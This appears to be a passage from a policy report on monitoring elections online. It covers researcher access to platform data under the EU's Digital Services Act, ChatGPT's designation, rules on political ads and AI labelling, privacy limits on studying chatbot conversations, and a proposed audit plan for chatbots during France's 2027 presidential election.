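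Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. Non-public data include logs of what users saw and records of moderators' decisions, according to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026). To get these, researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide them. Ireland's regulator is responsible for the vast majority of the platforms, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

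Companies treat requests for public data very differently. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests, and fined the company €120 million partly for this. Bruns cites tracking in which X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. The two figures for X may cover different periods or applicants. TikTok's approval rate doesn't guarantee good data. DW reported that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access.

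Some researchers have had to sue for data. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, lost a case against X over data on German elections because it had waited too long to go to court. It sued sooner ahead of Hungary's April 2026 election. On 17 February, less than two months before the vote, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the group public data covering January to June. The court ruled that researchers can enforce their right to data themselves, in the country where they work.

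The route to non-public data is slower still. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 election on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened (*If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). The request included content that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that its members were eligible researchers, because their documents were in a language the regulator couldn't accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and think strict checks are reasonable for such sensitive data.

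According to Bruns, no regulator had approved a request for non-public data by mid-September 2026. Applicants can expect to wait about 80 working days (16 weeks) for a decision. That may be fast enough to reconstruct a past election, but it is too slow to warn voters during a campaign. Researchers must also justify the data they ask for without knowing exactly what a platform records. *Seeing in the dark* (2026) therefore argues that they need broad access to data on how a whole platform operates, as well as on individual users.

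### Do these rules cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services. It classified the chatbot as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI systems. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) also reports that the Commission was already investigating X's chatbot, Grok, under the same law.

ChatGPT's extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) start in January 2027, but it is unclear how much of the product they cover. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but the chatbot also answers many questions without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of those answers too, because the chat function is arguably a "related system". This matters for elections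 because a slant from training or hidden instructions would also appear when ChatGPT doesn't search.

Researchers will gain the right to any data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which won't include other people's private conversations. They will have to request internal records through the regulator, which is a slow process. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, has already tried this for Google's AI search summaries. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, which would be a useful measure of exposure.

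### Advertisements and AI labels

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required platforms to label political advertisements, archive them and disclose who paid for them and whom they targeted. It also bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote, according to MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*. Meta and Google responded by refusing all political advertising in the EU.

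Platforms' bans on political ads made political advertising harder to monitor. The civil liberties group Liberties found that transparency in Hungary had declined since the bans, partly because Google removed its archive of political ads. Political ads continued to appear on Meta's platforms, but an ad that nobody classifies as political doesn't trigger the disclosure rules. In January 2026, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed that the country had not yet named an authority to enforce the regulation. Liberties found few documented cases on TikTok but warned that this might reflect poor visibility rather than good enforcement.

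On 12 October 2026 the European Commission launched a pilot version of a central archive for online political ads. Each ad must stay there for seven years after it last ran, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The archive should make ordinary campaigns much easier to study, but covert sponsors have good reason to keep their ads out of it by not declaring them as political.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). People who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also tell their audience that the material is AI-made. The rule on text exempts material that a person has reviewed and for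 which somebody takes editorial responsibility. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that material in circulation before 2 August doesn't need marking.

Bode and Groome report that the United States has no federal law on AI in elections. State laws on deceptive AI material mostly apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found no court cases settling which uses of AI these laws cover. Campaign spending reports can also miss AI use, because candidates can report AI software together with other tools, and those who use free chatbots have nothing to report. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed a federal label for simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, but it would not reveal what chatbots say to voters in private.

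### What monitors have lost and gained

Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. The study of Russian tweets in 2016 depended on collecting 1.2 billion posts, and few universities could now afford to collect that many on X. Twitter also used to publish large archives of posts it had removed from state-backed campaigns, but it stopped after Elon Musk bought the company.

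Research centres and government offices have shrunk or closed as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped track false claims during the 2020 and 2022 US elections, lost most of its staff by mid-2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations, though Stanford denied dismantling it. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress didn't renew it, and the department shut its successor four months later. The administration also dismantled the FBI and intelligence units that watched for foreign influence on American elections. International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* urges other donors to make up for reduced US support for democracy abroad.

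Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that a US congressional committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the United States imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the DSA. Such pressure could discourage researchers from doing the work even where they have a legal right to the data.

The most useful new source is donated conversations. Zu combined three public collections. WildChat has about 3.2 million conversations from users of a public ChatGPT service who agreed to release them. Another million come from a website where people compare models, and about 129,000 from links that users chose to share. Only WildChat includes users' approximate locations. None of the three collections is representative. The newest conversations date from October 2025, so the collections can't show what voters read before the 2026 midterms.

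Volunteers can also install software that records what they see. Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory collects such data through a browser extension and a phone app. This lets researchers observe a platform without its permission.

AI companies have begun to study their own logs without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations, leave out personal details and group similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. With Clio, Anthropic reported that election-related activity rose from under 0.5% of use to just over 1% before the 2024 US election, but outsiders can't check such figures.

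Public registers, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect reports of harm from AI. Because they draw mostly on news coverage, they are better for finding cases than for counting them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a new searchable library of the risk assessments and audits that companies must publish under the DSA.

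### Can monitors study conversations without exposing people?

People ask chatbots whether to leave a party, how to join a protest or how to complain about an official. A government that could read those questions would have a list of its critics. Even a well-meaning government might leave the records to a successor that wanted to punish those critics. Logs can also reach outsiders for reasons unrelated to elections. In November 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

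Removing names offers limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified a 62-year-old widow from her searches. In July 2026 the Commission decided that Google must share search data with competitors, including some chatbots. Google called the privacy protections "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*. Google has a commercial reason to object, but Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* also finds weaknesses, even though the method for filtering out risky searches has improved.

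A safer compromise is to publish only totals for groups above a minimum size, but this can hide a local slant. In Harwick, about 800 of the 10,000 voters might ask a chatbot about the election, including 40 who ask about the hospital. If the company withholds totals for groups smaller than 100, researchers would see the total for the 800 but not for the 40, and wouldn't notice if someone had slanted only the answers about the hospital.

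Researchers could also send their analysis to the company's computers and receive only the results. The conversations never leave the company, but researchers have to trust that the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had prepared for academics left out about half of its American users. An independent auditor could check for such errors but would need access to the sensitive records.

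Consent solves part of the problem. Software on a volunteer's device can remove names and let her delete anything she doesn't want to share before it sends the rest. But she may delete the political conversations researchers need, and her messages may contain private details about friends who never agreed to take part.

The DSA gives researchers access to non-public data, but regulators decide which researchers qualify. Concentrating these decisions in Ireland causes delays, but it also means that a government usually can't choose who studies its own election. Critics see the whole system as political control. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how Republicans in Congress presented the Commission's decision on X as censorship. Giving researchers access to public posts doesn't remove any speech. The fear of government misuse is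 much stronger for private conversations, and is a good reason to keep the raw text away from officials.

### A plan for one election

France will elect a president in April 2027, a few months after ChatGPT's new duties begin. A university group could monitor the leading chatbots during that campaign without waiting for the regulator. A request for internal data filed in early January would probably be answered after the first round of voting.

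In January the group would publish its measures and the results it would count as a slant. It might choose four chatbots and ten measures, such as how often a chatbot suggests each candidate to voters with invented profiles, or how often it omits a declared candidate. Publishing the measures and criteria in advance would stop the group from searching its results for something alarming. The Dutch data protection authority has already shown how to build the profiles.

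Every week, the group would put the same questions to each chatbot from accounts in several regions, with web search on and off. It would keep a third of the questions secret so companies couldn't prepare for them. It would publish a digital fingerprint of the secret list so anyone could later confirm that the list hadn't changed. Frequent audits of this kind already exist, including MIT's in 2024 and the AI Watchman project.

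With a panel of consenting users, the group could see what real voters read. If it recruited 5,000 adults and 8% used chatbots for election information, as in the United States, about 400 panelists would be such users, and ten political conversations from each would give 4,000. If one in 1,000 political conversations were slanted, spread evenly among users, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. The group would repeat any suspicious conversation on fresh accounts to see whether the slant recurred. The panel would be too small to measure a change in votes. Princeton has tested this approach on a small scale with 160 ChatGPT users, but no permanent panel of 5,000 appears to exist for chatbots.

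The group would also ask each company to deposit every model version, every set of hidden instructions and the date of each change with an independent university or archive. The names of the staff who approved a change could stay sealed unless a court asked for them. Published instructions provide part of this record, but no company is known to deposit all of it. If a company refused, the group could ask its chatbot the same 50 questions every day and note when the answers suddenly changed. This would help date many of the company's changes, but it wouldn't identify who made them.

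The group would need a strict rule for going public. Ten measures on four chatbots over 14 weeks give 560 results, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 28 false alarms. The group should instead require a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, two weeks in a row. This would produce about one false alarm in 20 such elections, if chance errors were unrelated from week to week. The slant should also appear in the secret questions, and a second team should find it independently. The group would then give the company 48 hours to respond before publishing its evidence. It would state whether it had shown only a slant, or also who caused it and how many people it reached.

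Under a rule Canada has had since 2019, a panel of senior civil servants decides during the campaign whether an incident is serious enough to announce. It announced nothing in the 2019 or 2021 elections. A university group would be more independent of the government, but it would face the same difficulty in the last days before a vote, when nobody has time to check or answer an accusation. It could decide in advance that after the final Friday it will announce nothing about slant and warn voters only about false instructions on when or where to vote. An operator who knew the rule could wait until Saturday, so the group should keep collecting answers through election day and publish its findings afterwards.
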